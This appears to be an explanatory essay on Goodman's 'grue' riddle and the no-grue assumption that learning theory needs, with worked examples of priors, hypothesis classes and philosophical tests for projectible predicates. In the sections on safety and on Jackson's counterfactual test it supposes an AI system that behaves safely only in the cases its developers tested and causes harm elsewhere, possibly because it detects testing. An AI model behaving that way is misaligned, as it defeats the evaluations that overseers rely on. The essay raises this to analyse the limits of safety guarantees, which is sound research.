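# Grue and the No-Grue Assumption in Learning Theory for AI Safety

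## Goodman's riddle and what a learner has to assume

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. A gem dealer who has seen only green emeralds reasons inductively when he expects the next one to be green. Machine learning is similar, since a program fits a rule to examples and then applies it to new inputs. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman described a difficulty for all such reasoning, which he called the new riddle of induction and built around an invented word, "grue". The same difficulty arises whenever researchers try to guarantee that an AI system will behave safely, because the guarantee has to cover situations they did not examine. They need a premise, called a no-grue assumption, that rules out certain odd alternatives that are also consistent with the evidence.

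### The emeralds

Suppose people have examined a thousand emeralds before some time t, and every one was green. Goodman's new predicate, "grue", applies to things examined before t if they are green, and to all other things, whether examined later or never, if they are blue.

The thousand emeralds were green and were examined before t, so they were all grue as well. Speaks (2006) compares two arguments in the lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction*. One has a thousand premises of the form "this emerald is green" and concludes that all emeralds are green, and the other replaces "green" with "grue" throughout. The same observations make every premise in both arguments true. But if the next emerald is dug up after t, the first conclusion implies that it is green and the second implies that it is blue. Speaks sees two options. We can reject the argument about green too, and induction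 with it, or we can find a relevant difference between the two arguments. Goodman took the second option. He called a predicate projectible if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved cases, and he wanted to know what makes "green" projectible and "grue" not.

Under Goodman's definition of grue, no emerald changes colour. If all emeralds are grue, the ones examined before t are always green and the rest are always blue. Many retellings instead have grue emeralds turn from green to blue at t. Marcus Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), for instance, describes grue as "green till y2020 and blue thereafter", and *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) has a similar version. Goodman later called this reading a common misunderstanding, though he granted that a version about momentary stages of objects raises basically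 the same riddle. His original version fits machine learning better, because the worry there is that a different rule applies to photographs outside the training set, not that the photographs in it change when training ends.

### Hume's problem and Goodman's

David Hume had already asked in 1739 why any regularity should continue. He argued that what people have observed does not logically imply anything about what they have not. The sun has risen every day so far, but it could fail to rise tomorrow without contradiction. Appealing to the past success of such predictions is circular, because it assumes that the future will resemble the past.

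Goodman's riddle remains even if we reject Hume's scepticism and assume that nature is uniform. If emeralds examined after t turn out green, they are uniform in being green, and if they turn out blue, they are uniform in being grue. Either way, one regularity continues and another ends, so the assumption of uniformity alone favours neither prediction. Hume thought people make predictions out of habit, because they see one thing follow another often enough to expect it. Goodman replied that people form habits about only some of the regularities they observe, and he asked which ones they ought to project.

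The same question arises with ordinary words. In one of Goodman's examples, a piece of copper conducts electricity, which gives some reason to think that the next piece will. In another, a man in a certain room happens to be a third son, which gives no reason to think that the man beside him is one. Both observations are instances of generalizations, "all copper conducts electricity" and "all men in this room are third sons", but only the first supports a prediction about other cases.

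### Bleen, and why the definition is not to blame

It is natural to suspect a trick. "Grue" mentions a time, and it joins two unrelated conditions with an "or", while "green" seems to do neither. Goodman answered with a companion predicate. A thing examined before t is bleen if it is blue; any other thing is bleen if it is green. The two vocabularies then line up like this:

| Examined before t? | Ordinary word | Goodman's word |
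|---|---|---|
| Yes | green | grue |
| Yes | blue | bleen |
| No | green | bleen |
| No | blue | grue |

Someone who knows "green" and "blue" can learn what "grue" and "bleen" mean by reading the table from left to right, and someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" can learn "green" and "blue" by reading it from right to left. To the second speaker, a thing is green if it is grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t. The definition of "blue" is the same with "grue" and "bleen" exchanged. In both directions, the translation keeps the pairing for things examined before t and swaps it for everything else. So if the first speaker objects that the definition of "grue" mentions a time, the second can make the same objection to "green", with the same formal justification.

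An appeal to simplicity meets the same obstacle. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson notes that to express the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, a speaker of the grue language would have to say that all emeralds are grue before January 1, 2030, and bleen afterwards. That is longer than saying that all emeralds are grue, so in this language Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler hypothesis, favors grue. Aaronson comments that people who define their basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should not be surprised to predict badly. That seems right, but it presupposes knowing which concepts fit the world, and a learner that has seen only green emeralds does not know this.

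The symmetry between "green" and "grue" applies only to their definitions. The two may still differ in how people tell that a thing is green, in the physics of colour, or in the history of the words. Goodman looked to that history for his own solution, since people have successfully projected "green" many times and have never projected "grue".

### The parts of a learner

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example small enough to work by hand. An unknown rule takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. Arithmetic wraps round after 18, as hours do on a clock. The learner has seen the rule return 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and must predict what it returns for 0.

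These three pairs are the data. The learner represents each input by its features, which are the properties that its rules can refer to. Here the only feature is the number x. The rules the learner can consider form its hypothesis class, usually written H. A Bayesian learner also has a prior, which is the weight it gives each rule before it sees any data.

Most people would guess the rule

$$f_1(x) = x,$$

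which sends 0 to 0. But another rule fits just as well:

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11).$$

The added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so $f_2$ agrees with $f_1$ on everything the learner has seen. At 0 the product is −352, which wraps round to 9, and $f_2$ sends 0 to 9. $f_2$ is a grue-like hypothesis because it matches a simpler-looking rule on all the data and departs from it elsewhere.

The choice of class can settle which rule to pick. If H contains only straight lines, rules of the form $a_1x + a_0$, then only $f_1$ of its 361 rules fits the data. Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule fitted to a sample will hold up on new cases, offers some support for choosing a small class, because a rule in it is unlikely to fit the data by luck. Lucky fits are more likely in a large class. Of the 130,321 rules of cubic form or lower, 19 pass through all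 three points, and they give 19 different answers for 0. But Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the rules of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$ also make up a class of 361, in which only $f_2$ fits. They admit that this second class feels like cheating, because they built it after looking at the data, but they ask the reader what makes it look tailored when the class of straight lines does not. Without an intuitive preference for straight lines, the situation is formally symmetric, since each class does well if its own rule is the true one and badly if the other rule is.

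A learner that admits every possible function and weights them all equally memorises the cases it has seen but learns nothing about the others. Here, 19<sup>16</sup> functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the three observations, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible answers for 0. Each answer therefore still has probability 1/19, as it did before the learner saw any data. To predict at all, the learner needs an inductive bias, which is a preference for some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well.

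The choice of features can also supply the bias, though less visibly. Suppose the designers describe each input to the learner by the value of $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ instead of by $x$. Both descriptions give 4, 8 and 11 on the three training cases, so no one could tell from the data which one the learner has. The learner's simplest rule is still "return the feature", but that rule is now $f_2$.

### The riddle in one line of probability

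For a Bayesian learner the whole difficulty fits into one equation. Let D be the observation that all the emeralds examined before t were green, and take as given which stones people examined. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(\text{all green}\mid D)}{P(\text{all grue}\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid \text{all green})}{P(D\mid \text{all grue})}\times\frac{P(\text{all green})}{P(\text{all grue})}.$$

The middle fraction compares how well the two hypotheses predicted the data. Both predicted with certainty that every one of those stones would be green, so the fraction equals 1. The posterior odds (the odds after the evidence) therefore equal the prior odds. A learner that starts at 99 to 1 in favour of green is still at 99 to 1 after a thousand or a million emeralds.

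The observations eliminate "all emeralds are blue" and many other hypotheses. Both survivors may therefore become more probable than they were, but the observations cannot change how probable one is relative to the other. A single green emerald examined after t would refute the grue hypothesis. But t was arbitrary, and a different grue-like predicate exists for every possible date, so however long the observations go on, some grue-like hypotheses will have dates still in the future. If the learner favours green over all of these, that preference was already in its prior.

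### Three places to put the assumption

A no-grue assumption can therefore attach to the features, to the hypothesis class or to the prior. The three versions call for different justifications.

A no-grue assumption about features is that none of the properties a learner uses to describe its cases is grue-like. This alone does not keep "grue" out, because a learner whose features include both colour and date of examination can construct it, unless its hypothesis class is too poor to combine them. It is also not obvious in advance which predicates to exclude. Stuart Armstrong, in *green emeralds grue diamonds*, imagines a planet with several green suns that are always in the sky and a blue sun that rises and sets. Emeralds there always glow green, while diamonds glow green when only the green suns are up and blue once the blue sun has risen. If t is the rising of the blue sun, "grue" correctly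 describes diamonds. A designer who had excluded "grue" from the features as unnatural would have made diamonds harder to predict.

The assumption about the class allows the features to express a grue-like rule but leaves the rule out of H. For example, $f_2$ can be written using only x, but a learner whose H is the class of straight lines never considers it. This works well if $f_1$ is true, but if $f_2$ is true, the learner cannot find it from any amount of data. Here the no-grue assumption conflicts with another standard premise, realizability, the assumption that the true rule is in H. Enlarging H makes realizability more plausible but also admits more grue-like rivals to the true rule, and shrinking H does the reverse.

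One can also include the grue-like hypotheses in the class and assume that their combined prior weight is too small to matter. This is more forgiving than leaving them out, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. Under Bayes' theorem, a weight of zero stays at zero, while a small positive weight can grow if the evidence starts to favor the hypothesis. But this assumption is harder to state, because what counts as too small depends on the stakes. A one-in-ten-thousand chance may be negligible for a film recommendation but unacceptable for a system that controls a power grid. The weights also have to be small in total, not just individually, because there may be a grue-like hypothesis for every future date and every untested input.

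### Why the assumption matters for safety

Goodman's riddle applies to safety testing when "behaves safely" replaces "green" and the end of testing replaces t. Every successful test then supports the hypothesis that the system behaves safely, but it equally supports the hypothesis that the system behaves safely in the cases its developers examined and does harm in others. The second hypothesis deserves more attention here than it does for gems, which cannot respond to whether someone has examined them. A computer program that takes as input the date, or other signs of where it is running, can follow a rule that depends on them.

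The concern remains even when the error rate is low. In *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, Jessica Taylor notes that for some hypothesis classes one can bound the total number of mistakes a learner will make, even if an adversary chooses the cases. But the bound does not limit when the mistakes occur, and one could fall on what she calls a pivotal decision. If the learner has seen nothing similar to that decision, she thinks it unreasonable to expect the right answer. A reader of her essay suspected that a great deal depends on the choice of hypothesis class.

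*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) assumes that an AI system is competent and optimal, and finds that its observed behaviour partially determines what it will do in a new environment. An observer does not know the system's internal model of the world, and different actions may be optimal under different models. The assumption and the observed behaviour together therefore narrow the system's possible future behaviour to a range, but not to a single prediction.

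Few of these authors use the word "grue", and the phrase "no-grue assumption" is rare. Drafts of *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), a paper about an AI system sealed in a room, use it as the name of a premise. The idea is common, however. Machine-learning researchers deal with it when they discuss inductive bias or distribution shift (a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it is given later). Occasionally someone makes the link to Goodman explicit, as Cameron Buckner does in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a study of images that people recognise easily but neural networks misclassify. Researchers trace many of these errors to features that the networks detect but humans find incomprehensible. Buckner argues that this forces us to reconsider Goodman's question of which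 features a learner should project.

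## Philosophical tests for telling green from grue

Goodman first posed the riddle in 1946, using marbles from a bowl instead of emeralds, and philosophers have offered solutions ever since. Douglas Stalker, who edited a 1994 collection of papers on grue, counted about twenty kinds. Most are tests, meaning rules that "green" should pass and "grue" should fail. It is easy to invent such a rule but harder to explain why the predicates that pass it will keep predicting correctly. Anyone who relies on the predictions needs that explanation before t, while both predicates still fit every observation.

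### Predicates that mention a time

The most obvious difference is that the definition of "grue" mentions a time. Rudolf Carnap made this into a rule in 1947, while building a logic of induction that would calculate how strongly one sentence supports another from the form of the two sentences. He called a property purely qualitative if we can express it without naming any particular thing, place or time. Being green is one example. He called a property purely positional if we can express it using only such names, as we can for being either the first marble or the seventh. Grue mixes the two. Carnap proposed that we may project purely qualitative properties, but not purely positional or mixed ones.

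Goodman replied that the two vocabularies are symmetric, since a grue speaker has to mention a date to define "green". Carnap held that this misses the point, because whether a property is simple doesn't depend on the language used to define it and can be settled by analysing its meaning. But he gave no procedure for the analysis that a grue speaker would have to accept. Without one, the rule amounts to a list of properties that Carnap chose to approve, including green.

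The rule also excludes too much. Zoologists make sound predictions about arctic animals, though "arctic" refers to a place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives an example from cosmology, where good hypotheses use the concept of occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang, which depends on a position in time.

At the same time, a rule of this kind lets some grue-like hypotheses through. In the arithmetic example, the rule $f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ looks suspicious because one can read the three training cases off it. Multiply it out, with the numbers still wrapping round after 18, and it becomes

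$$f_2(x) = x^3 - 4x^2 + 13x + 9.$$

The training cases no longer appear in the formula, but the function is the same. Someone who checks definitions for references to the observed cases will find nothing wrong with it. Carl Hempel, who had defined confirmation in purely formal terms, later conceded that formal criteria alone cannot identify the predicates fit for projection.

Some philosophers based the test on perception instead of definitions. Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein argued in 1960 that a person can see that a thing is green but must also know the date to tell that it is grue. Gemes (1987), in *The World in Itself*, discusses a related claim, that people can learn "green" by having someone point at samples but cannot learn "grue" that way. He imagines a man whose physiology will change at t, so that blue things then look to him as green things did before, and green things look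 as blue things did. This man can learn "grue" from samples but not "green". Presumably nobody is like him, but what people can learn from samples still depends partly on their bodies, and Gemes asks why human physiology should have any "purchase on the structure of the universe".

The same question applies to a machine with a camera. If its sensor returns one reading for green light and another for blue, "green" will be easier for the machine to use than "grue", which also requires a clock. But an engineer chose that sensor, so in the terms of the first section, the no-grue assumption is now built into the choice of features.

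### Entrenchment

Goodman's test depends on what people have predicted in the past. He says people project a hypothesis when they adopt it after some of its instances have turned out true and while others are still open. A hypothesis is a candidate for projection if it has some positive instances, no negative ones, and some cases nobody has examined. Before time t, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both qualify.

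When two hypotheses conflict, Goodman compares how well entrenched their predicates are, meaning how often people have projected them before. A hypothesis overrides its rival if its predicate is much better entrenched and it doesn't conflict with another hypothesis whose predicate is better entrenched still. The green hypothesis overrides the grue one because people have projected "green" many times and "grue" never. If neither predicate is much better entrenched than the other, the rule supports neither prediction.

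Goodman took care that this rule would not ban every new word. Entrenchment belongs to the class of things a word picks out, so a new synonym for "green" is as entrenched as "green" itself. The rule also allows a new predicate that conflicts with no better-entrenched one. And some new predicates inherit entrenchment from what Goodman called a parent, a predicate that applies to whole classes of things. If bag B arrived this morning, "marbles in bag B" has no record of its own, but people have made many predictions about bagfuls of marbles, so it has a better standing than a new predicate for an arbitrary collection of marbles.

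A new scientific term does well under these rules if it opens a new subject, but less well if it regroups familiar things. People once classified whales as fish. A naturalist who expected a newly discovered whale to have lungs, because whales are mammals, went against an older and better entrenched classification. Goodman can rightly reply that finding a whale without gills eliminates the old hypothesis by giving it a negative instance, but until someone looked, the rules would have favoured the wrong prediction.

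The rule gives no answer for a machine with no history. The machine has projected nothing, so every predicate ties at zero entrenchment and no hypothesis overrides any other. Its designers could give it the human record by building in human vocabulary, but that record covers only the properties that people have words for, or have at least made predictions about. The features that Buckner discusses, which neural networks detect and humans find incomprehensible, have no entrenchment in that record. The rule would therefore favor any familiar predicate that conflicted with them, even where these features predicted better.

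A more basic objection is that entrenchment seems accidental. If our ancestors had spoken of grue and bleen, "grue" would have the long record, and by the same rule we would expect blue emeralds. It is also unclear what the record contains, because everything that people correctly called "green" before t was also grue, so past usage fits both readings of the word. Saul Kripke pressed this difficulty in 1982.

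Goodman could accept the first point because he was not trying to show that projections of entrenched predicates come true. He thought that people justify rules of inference by fitting them to the inferences they accept, and justify particular inferences by fitting them to the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) credits him with describing this technique, which philosophers later named reflective equilibrium. On this view, entrenchment correctly describes which predictions our practice counts as valid. A safety guarantee depends instead on whether the emerald will in fact be green.

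### Natural kinds and natural properties

Other philosophers looked for the difference between green and grue in the world. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, connected the grue puzzle to "an innate flair that we have for natural kinds". A natural kind, such as gold or electrons, is a grouping that reflects how things are and not just what interests us. For Quine, a projectible predicate is one that is true of all and only the things of a kind. Green things resemble one another and form a kind, while a green emerald examined today and a blue one dug up after t do not.

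Quine thought that people are born with standards of similarity, and that learning would be impossible without them. An animal that has been fed for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle, which it could not do if all stimuli seemed equally alike. Natural selection explains why the inborn standards suit the world reasonably well, since creatures that grouped things badly also predicted badly and left fewer descendants. People can revise these standards. Colour helps an animal find food but matters little in most of physics, and scientists have regrouped things in ways that support better predictions.

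But natural selection has so far operated only before t, so an ancestor with an inborn tendency to project "grue" would have eaten the same fruit and avoided the same snakes as one who projected "green". One can answer that the grue-projecting brain would need a mechanism to track the date and switch at t, and that evolution is unlikely to build a mechanism that has never been useful. This is a good biological argument, but people learned their biology by induction from observations all made before t. Quine knew that his explanation was circular if taken as a justification of induction. He was already willing to rely on science, and he meant it as a scientific account of why induction works.

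David Lewis gave the idea a more systematic form. In the loosest sense of "property", any class of things, however miscellaneous, corresponds to a property, so there are far too many properties for the notion to explain anything. Such properties carve reality "at the joints—and everywhere else as well", as Lewis put it in a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis’s Metaphysics*. Lewis therefore singled out a small number of perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge, and ranked the rest by how simply one can define them from these. In the examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Natural Properties*, being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish, and being green is more natural than being grue.

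This suggests the rule "project the more natural property". Lewis came close to it in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), where he argued that anyone interpreting another person's beliefs should presume that the person takes things to be green and not grue. But his rule concerns how to interpret beliefs, not how to predict the color of emeralds. The blog post *Naturalness and Projectibility* points out that Lewis used natural properties for many purposes but never listed solving Goodman's riddle among them. It suggests that he either found the solution too obvious to repeat or thought it did not work.

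Gemes gives a reason to doubt that appealing to real properties can tell green from grue. Suppose there are real properties, and a thing really changes only when it loses one of them and gains another. Then "the future will resemble the past in its real properties" is a definite claim, but its predictions depend on which properties are real. It predicts green emeralds if green is real and blue ones if grue is. Gemes argues that believers in natural properties have replaced a problem about what exists with a problem about how anyone could know it.

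Gemes argues that appealing to microscopic structure doesn't separate green from grue, because the riddle also arises for structures. Suppose green things have structure X and blue things have structure Y. An emerald that is green before t and blue afterwards would then change from X to Y. But Gemes defines a structure greX, which a thing has if it has X before t or Y from t onwards, and a counterpart blY with X and Y exchanged. The emerald that turns blue keeps greX throughout, while the one that stays green changes from greX to blY. Every microscope reading taken before t fits either description. Gemes uses the version of the riddle in which a single emerald would change colour, but the construction also works for the version that compares emeralds examined before t with others.

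He concludes that change exists only relative to a set of predicates, much as motion is relative to a frame of reference. Even if he is wrong and some predicates are objectively natural, as Lewis held, a learner cannot identify them by checking which predicates fit its data, because the gruesome versions fit too. A designer who assumes that a system's features are natural may be right, but needs grounds other than fit to the data. Some researchers hope to find them in statistical signs of naturalness.

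### How the sample came about

In 1975 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson proposed that the problem with "grue" lies in how people use the sample, not in a defect of the predicate. Suppose someone has seen only cooked lobsters, all of them red. This person should not conclude that the lobsters in the sea are red, because the ones they saw would not have been red if nobody had cooked them.

Jackson turned this into a general condition. Every F in a sample has a property H and is G. This does not support the prediction that Fs without H are also G if we know that the sampled Fs would not have been G without H. With lobsters, H is being cooked and G is being red. With emeralds, H is being examined before t and G is being grue. If nobody had examined a sampled emerald before t, it would still have been green, which would have made it bleen rather than grue. The condition therefore blocks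 the prediction that the other emeralds are grue, but not the prediction that they are green.

This approach has the advantage of not ruling out "grue" everywhere. On Armstrong's planet with the blue sun, a diamond would have glowed differently at another hour, and a prediction in terms of grue would pass. The test is whether the property depends on the conditions under which people collected the sample, which scientists routinely worry about.

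The main objection to Jackson is that his test also treats green and grue symmetrically, which Warren (2021) examines in detail in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*. A defender of grue can say that the emerald would still have been grue if nobody had examined it, and would therefore have been blue. Jackson's condition then blocks the prediction that unexamined emeralds are green. Adina Roskies argued in 2008 that any argument for Jackson's claim that the emerald would still have been green, over the claim that it would still have been grue, begs the question.

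Warren replies that the dispute is now about whether an emerald's colour depends on anyone examining it, which is a question of fact rather than words. Both sides accept the definition of "green" in terms of "grue" and "bleen". Someone who thinks the colour does depend on examination has to reject much of optics and chemistry. Scientists arrived at their theory of colour through long observation and explanation, and Warren sees nothing wrong with appealing to it when assessing a newly invented predicate. He concedes that this background knowledge must itself eventually be explained. Jackson seems to have known this, since Stalker told Warren that Jackson had once said a full defence would take a very long book.

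Christopher Dorst gives a more radical version of the objection, which does not change the physics. Philosophers usually explain a claim about what would have happened by taking the possible situations in which its "if" part holds and looking at those most similar to the actual one. "The emerald would have been green if nobody had examined it" is true if the emerald is green in the most similar situations where nobody examined it. But Dorst argues that a grue speaker thinks grue things look alike, and so would count the situations in which the emerald is blue as more similar. Warren answers that people who used "similar" and "would" so differently would not mean what we mean by those words, and so would not be contradicting us. Warren seems right about the words. Yet if the grue speaker still expects the next emerald to be blue, they disagree with us about the emerald, and only the background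 theory can settle that disagreement in advance.

Versions of the test differ in how much they demand. Jackson required the person making the prediction to know that the emeralds would still have been green if they had not been examined. Samir Okasha requires only that the person believe this, and Peter Godfrey-Smith only that it be true. Warren accordingly distinguishes justification, which depends on what a thinker has access to, from entitlement, which may depend on facts the thinker knows nothing about. A learning system could be entitled to its predictions simply because its features do not depend on how its designers gathered the data. But anyone who wants to guarantee the system's behaviour has to know that its features are independent of the data gathering.

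Jackson's condition also shows where the analogy between emeralds and safety tests fails. Projecting "behaves safely" beyond the tests requires believing that the system would have behaved safely even if nobody had been testing it. The physics of colour supports the matching claim that emeralds would have been green even if nobody had examined them, but the claim about the system may be false if the system can detect testing.

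Roberts (2014), in *Again With the Grue!*, also treats all predicates as equals and looks for the fault elsewhere. He builds on Donald Williams's 1947 defence of induction, which relies on the statistical syllogism: if most Fs are G, and x is an F, x is probably G, unless we know something that makes x a special case. In Roberts's example, most Swedes are socialists, so Petersen the Swede probably is too, unless we know he belongs to the Stockholm Ayn Rand Society. Williams applied this to samples. Most large samples from a population roughly match it, as a matter of arithmetic, so the large sample we have probably does too.

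The arithmetic holds for "grue" just as it does for "green". A sample of emeralds that are all green and all grue cannot match the population in both respects if the population contains many emeralds that nobody will examine before t. At least one of the two arguments must therefore involve a special case. The obvious candidate is that every emerald in the sample was examined before t, which is part of what makes a green emerald grue. If colour does not depend on examination, this makes the sample special with respect to grue and ordinary with respect to green. If grueness were independent of examination instead, the reverse would be true. To favour "green", the sampling argument therefore needs the same fact as Jackson's, that an emerald's colour does not depend on whether it is examined.

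### Two emeralds and a prior

Bayesians put the preference for green into the prior. The calculation needs only two emeralds, as Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, shows. Each is green (G) or blue (B), which gives four possible sequences: GG, GB, BG and BB. The learner sees the first emerald and predicts the second. If the first is green,

$$P(\text{second green}\mid\text{first green}) = \frac{P(GG)}{P(GG)+P(GB)}.$$

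Everything on the right-hand side comes from the prior.

If each sequence has a probability of 1/4, the answer is 1/2, the same as before the observation. The learner treats the emeralds as tosses of a fair coin, so it learns nothing from them. George Boole had noticed this by 1854.

A more promising way to assign prior probabilities starts from the number of green emeralds. There may be two, one or none, and a learner with no idea which can give each possibility 1/3. Two sequences, GB and BG, contain exactly one green emerald, so they split that 1/3 and get 1/6 each. If the first emerald is green, the probability that the second is also green is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, up from 1/2 before the first was observed. Induction therefore works with this kind of prior, which Thomas Bayes and Carnap both endorsed.

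But a learner can apply the same method to the number of grue emeralds. If t falls between the two observations, the first emerald is grue if green and the second is grue if blue. Both emeralds are then grue in GB and bleen in BG, so each of these sequences gets probability 1/3. GG and BB each contain one grue and one bleen emerald, so they split the remaining 1/3 and get 1/6 each. Neth calls this prior gruesome indifference.

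| | Equal weight to each sequence | Equal weight to each number of green emeralds | Equal weight to each number of grue emeralds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GG | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| GB | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| BG | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| BB | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second green, given first green | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Under gruesome indifference, seeing a green emerald lowers the probability that the next is green from 1/2 to 1/3. The prior is not biased for or against green as such, since it gives each emerald an even chance of being green before any are observed. Both learners represent ignorance by treating their alternatives equally, but they disagree because they count different alternatives.

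The disagreement grows with more data. Under the green recipe, the probability that the next emerald is green after n green ones is (n+1)/(n+2), however many emeralds there are in total. This formula goes back to Laplace. The gruesome recipe gives the same formula for grue. Suppose t falls after the thousandth emerald, and all thousand are green. Until then the two learners make the same predictions, because green and grue coincide. For the next emerald, the first learner gives green a probability of 1001/1002. The second gives 1001/1002 to grue, which now means blue, and leaves 1/1002 for green. Nobody could have told the two apart by scoring their predictions up to t, although anyone who could read their priors would have seen the difference at the start.

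Bayesians have looked for a principle that would exclude the gruesome prior. The leading candidate is exchangeability, which Bruno de Finetti made famous in 1937. A prior is exchangeable if the order of the outcomes makes no difference, so that any two sequences with the same number of green emeralds are equally probable. With two emeralds, the gruesome prior is exchangeable, because GB and BG both have probability 1/3. It could reasonably be the belief of someone who is drawing both stones from a box and is two-thirds confident that the box holds one of each colour. With three emeralds, and t still falling after the first, the gruesome prior is no longer exchangeable. GBB, in which all three emeralds are grue, has probability 1/4, while BBG, which also has one green emerald, has probability 1/12.

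Exchangeability therefore favours the green recipe, but one can also define exchangeability for grue, by requiring that sequences with the same number of grue emeralds be equally probable. That principle allows gruesome indifference and excludes the green recipe once there are three emeralds. So one must still choose between green and grue to decide which version of exchangeability to use.

Neth considers a way to break the tie without appealing to language. A prior that assigns probability 1 to GB and 0 to BG satisfies exchangeability for grue, since GB is the only sequence in which both emeralds are grue. But if someone draws the emeralds at random, and their colours do not depend on when they are drawn, a box with one green and one blue emerald could yield either order, so the prior misdescribes the situation whatever vocabulary one uses. This is a good reason to reject the prior when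 both conditions actually hold, and these are the same facts that Jackson needed. Someone who believes that probabilities are only personal degrees of belief can still say, as Brian Skyrms does, that the two kinds of exchangeability express different inductive judgements and that nothing objective decides between them.

Exchangeability excludes grue by ignoring order, but this also excludes real patterns in time. Suppose the emeralds alternate between green and blue for a long time. A sensible observer would eventually expect the alternation to continue, but a learner with the green recipe considers only how many emeralds have been green, so it keeps giving the next one a probability of about 1/2 of being green. Exchangeability also does not guarantee that a learner will learn. The coin-tossing prior is exchangeable for both green and grue, so it favours neither.

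*Bayes Slays Goodman's Grue*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, tries to distinguish green from grue with a physical example. Balls fall on a table with a hidden line across it, and an observer learns only whether each ball lands to the right or left of the line. A sceptic then defines "reft" as right before a time T and left afterwards, and "light" as the reverse. The essay argues that after T the ratio of right to left will stay the same, while the ratio of reft to light will invert, unless the line moves. This is true, but the sceptic was asking why we should expect the line to stay put after T. One reader of the essay appealed to simplicity instead, and another raised the difficulty from Aaronson's example by asking which programming language should be used to measure simplicity.

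### What the tests add to the data

Each of these tests can separate green from grue, but only by using something that neither logic nor the thousand emeralds supply. Carnap used a list of simple properties, and Goodman used the history of a language. The others rely on natural selection, the joints of nature, what would have happened to an unexamined stone, or a decision about what to count. Goodman (1984) later called what was missing "right categorization". An induction needs the right categories as well as certain formal relations between its sentences, but categories are not themselves true or false.

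Jackson's addition, by contrast, is the claim that an emerald's colour does not depend on whether anyone examines it. This claim could be false, and people have evidence for it from optics and chemistry as well as from emeralds. A gem dealer can reasonably rely on it, even though a grue speaker could reinterpret that evidence too. The designer of a learning system needs similar claims about the system's features, but for most features there is no theory as well tested as the physics of colour.

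## Finding natural features from statistical structure

Designers seldom have a theory of their features comparable to the physics of colour, so some researchers look for something they can measure instead. While Lewis asked which properties are natural in themselves, these researchers ask how easily a learner can find out about a property from the evidence, and whether separate pieces of evidence reveal the same thing.

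### Telling the colour without the date

In 2015 Stuart Armstrong wanted to pick out categories that an AI system could safely extend to new situations. He did not think the odd definition of "grue" counted against it, since useful concepts can have odd definitions too. He imagined a philosopher who adds up the inverse of a thing's height, its speed squared, its temperature and some complicated terms for its composition, and proposes to call the sum "energy". Physicists could hardly do without this quantity, even though its definition sounds ridiculous. If the formula used the inverse of the height cubed, the sum would be useless, at least in a universe with three dimensions of space.

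Armstrong looked instead at the evidence people expect to get. In a lit basement, we can see that a stone is green without knowing the time, and we can read a clock without seeing the stone. But we almost never learn that a stone is currently grue without knowing either its colour or the time. (Armstrong uses the version of the riddle about an object's current colour.) On the planet with the blue sun, people can learn this, because diamonds are grue there and a hardness test can identify a diamond at any time. So "grue" is a natural category on that planet but not on ours.

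A small calculation shows how much depends on the date. Let C be a stone's colour, with 0 for green and 1 for blue, and let T be the period, with 0 for before t and 1 for after. The two are independent, and each value is equally likely. Then "C xor T", which is 0 if C and T match and 1 if they differ, is 0 for a grue stone and 1 for a bleen one. Suppose that one view of the stone shows its colour with a 10% chance of error. We can measure the information in the view in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. About C, the view carries

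$$1 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

A stone's apparent color carries no information about C xor T when we have no idea of the date, because a stone that looks green is then equally likely to be grue or bleen.

Now suppose each view also shows the period, like a photograph with a date stamp. Anyone who knows the date can convert "green" into "grue" or "bleen" without losing information, so each view now carries 0.53 bits about C xor T, the same amount it still carries about C, and the two vocabularies are symmetric again.

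| What the learner sees | Bits about green or blue | Bits about grue or bleen |
|---|---|---|
| A view with no date, both periods equally likely | 0.53 | 0 |
| A view with no date, 90% likely to be before t | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| A view with the date | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The gem dealer is in the bottom row because she knows that t has not come yet. A learning system is also in that row if its inputs contain time stamps or other reliable signs of the period. The difference in the evidence is largest for a learner that has no idea of the date, and it disappears for one that is certain of it.

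In a second post Armstrong proposed a measure that is harder to defeat. For a category Z and a piece of evidence e, it uses the ratio

$$R(e) = \frac{P(\text{before } t \text{ and } Z\mid e)\;P(\text{after } t \text{ and not } Z\mid e)}{P(\text{before } t \text{ and not } Z\mid e)\;P(\text{after } t \text{ and } Z\mid e)}.$$

Z is natural if R stays the same whatever the evidence turns out to be, and the variance of log R measures how far Z falls short of this. In the example, if Z is "green", R is 1 both before and after the view. If Z is "grue", R starts at 1, rises to 81 if the stone looks green, and falls to 1/81 if it looks blue. Adding a clock does not change these numbers if the clock is sometimes wrong and its errors are independent of the camera's. With a perfect clock, R becomes zero divided by zero, a case Armstrong set aside.

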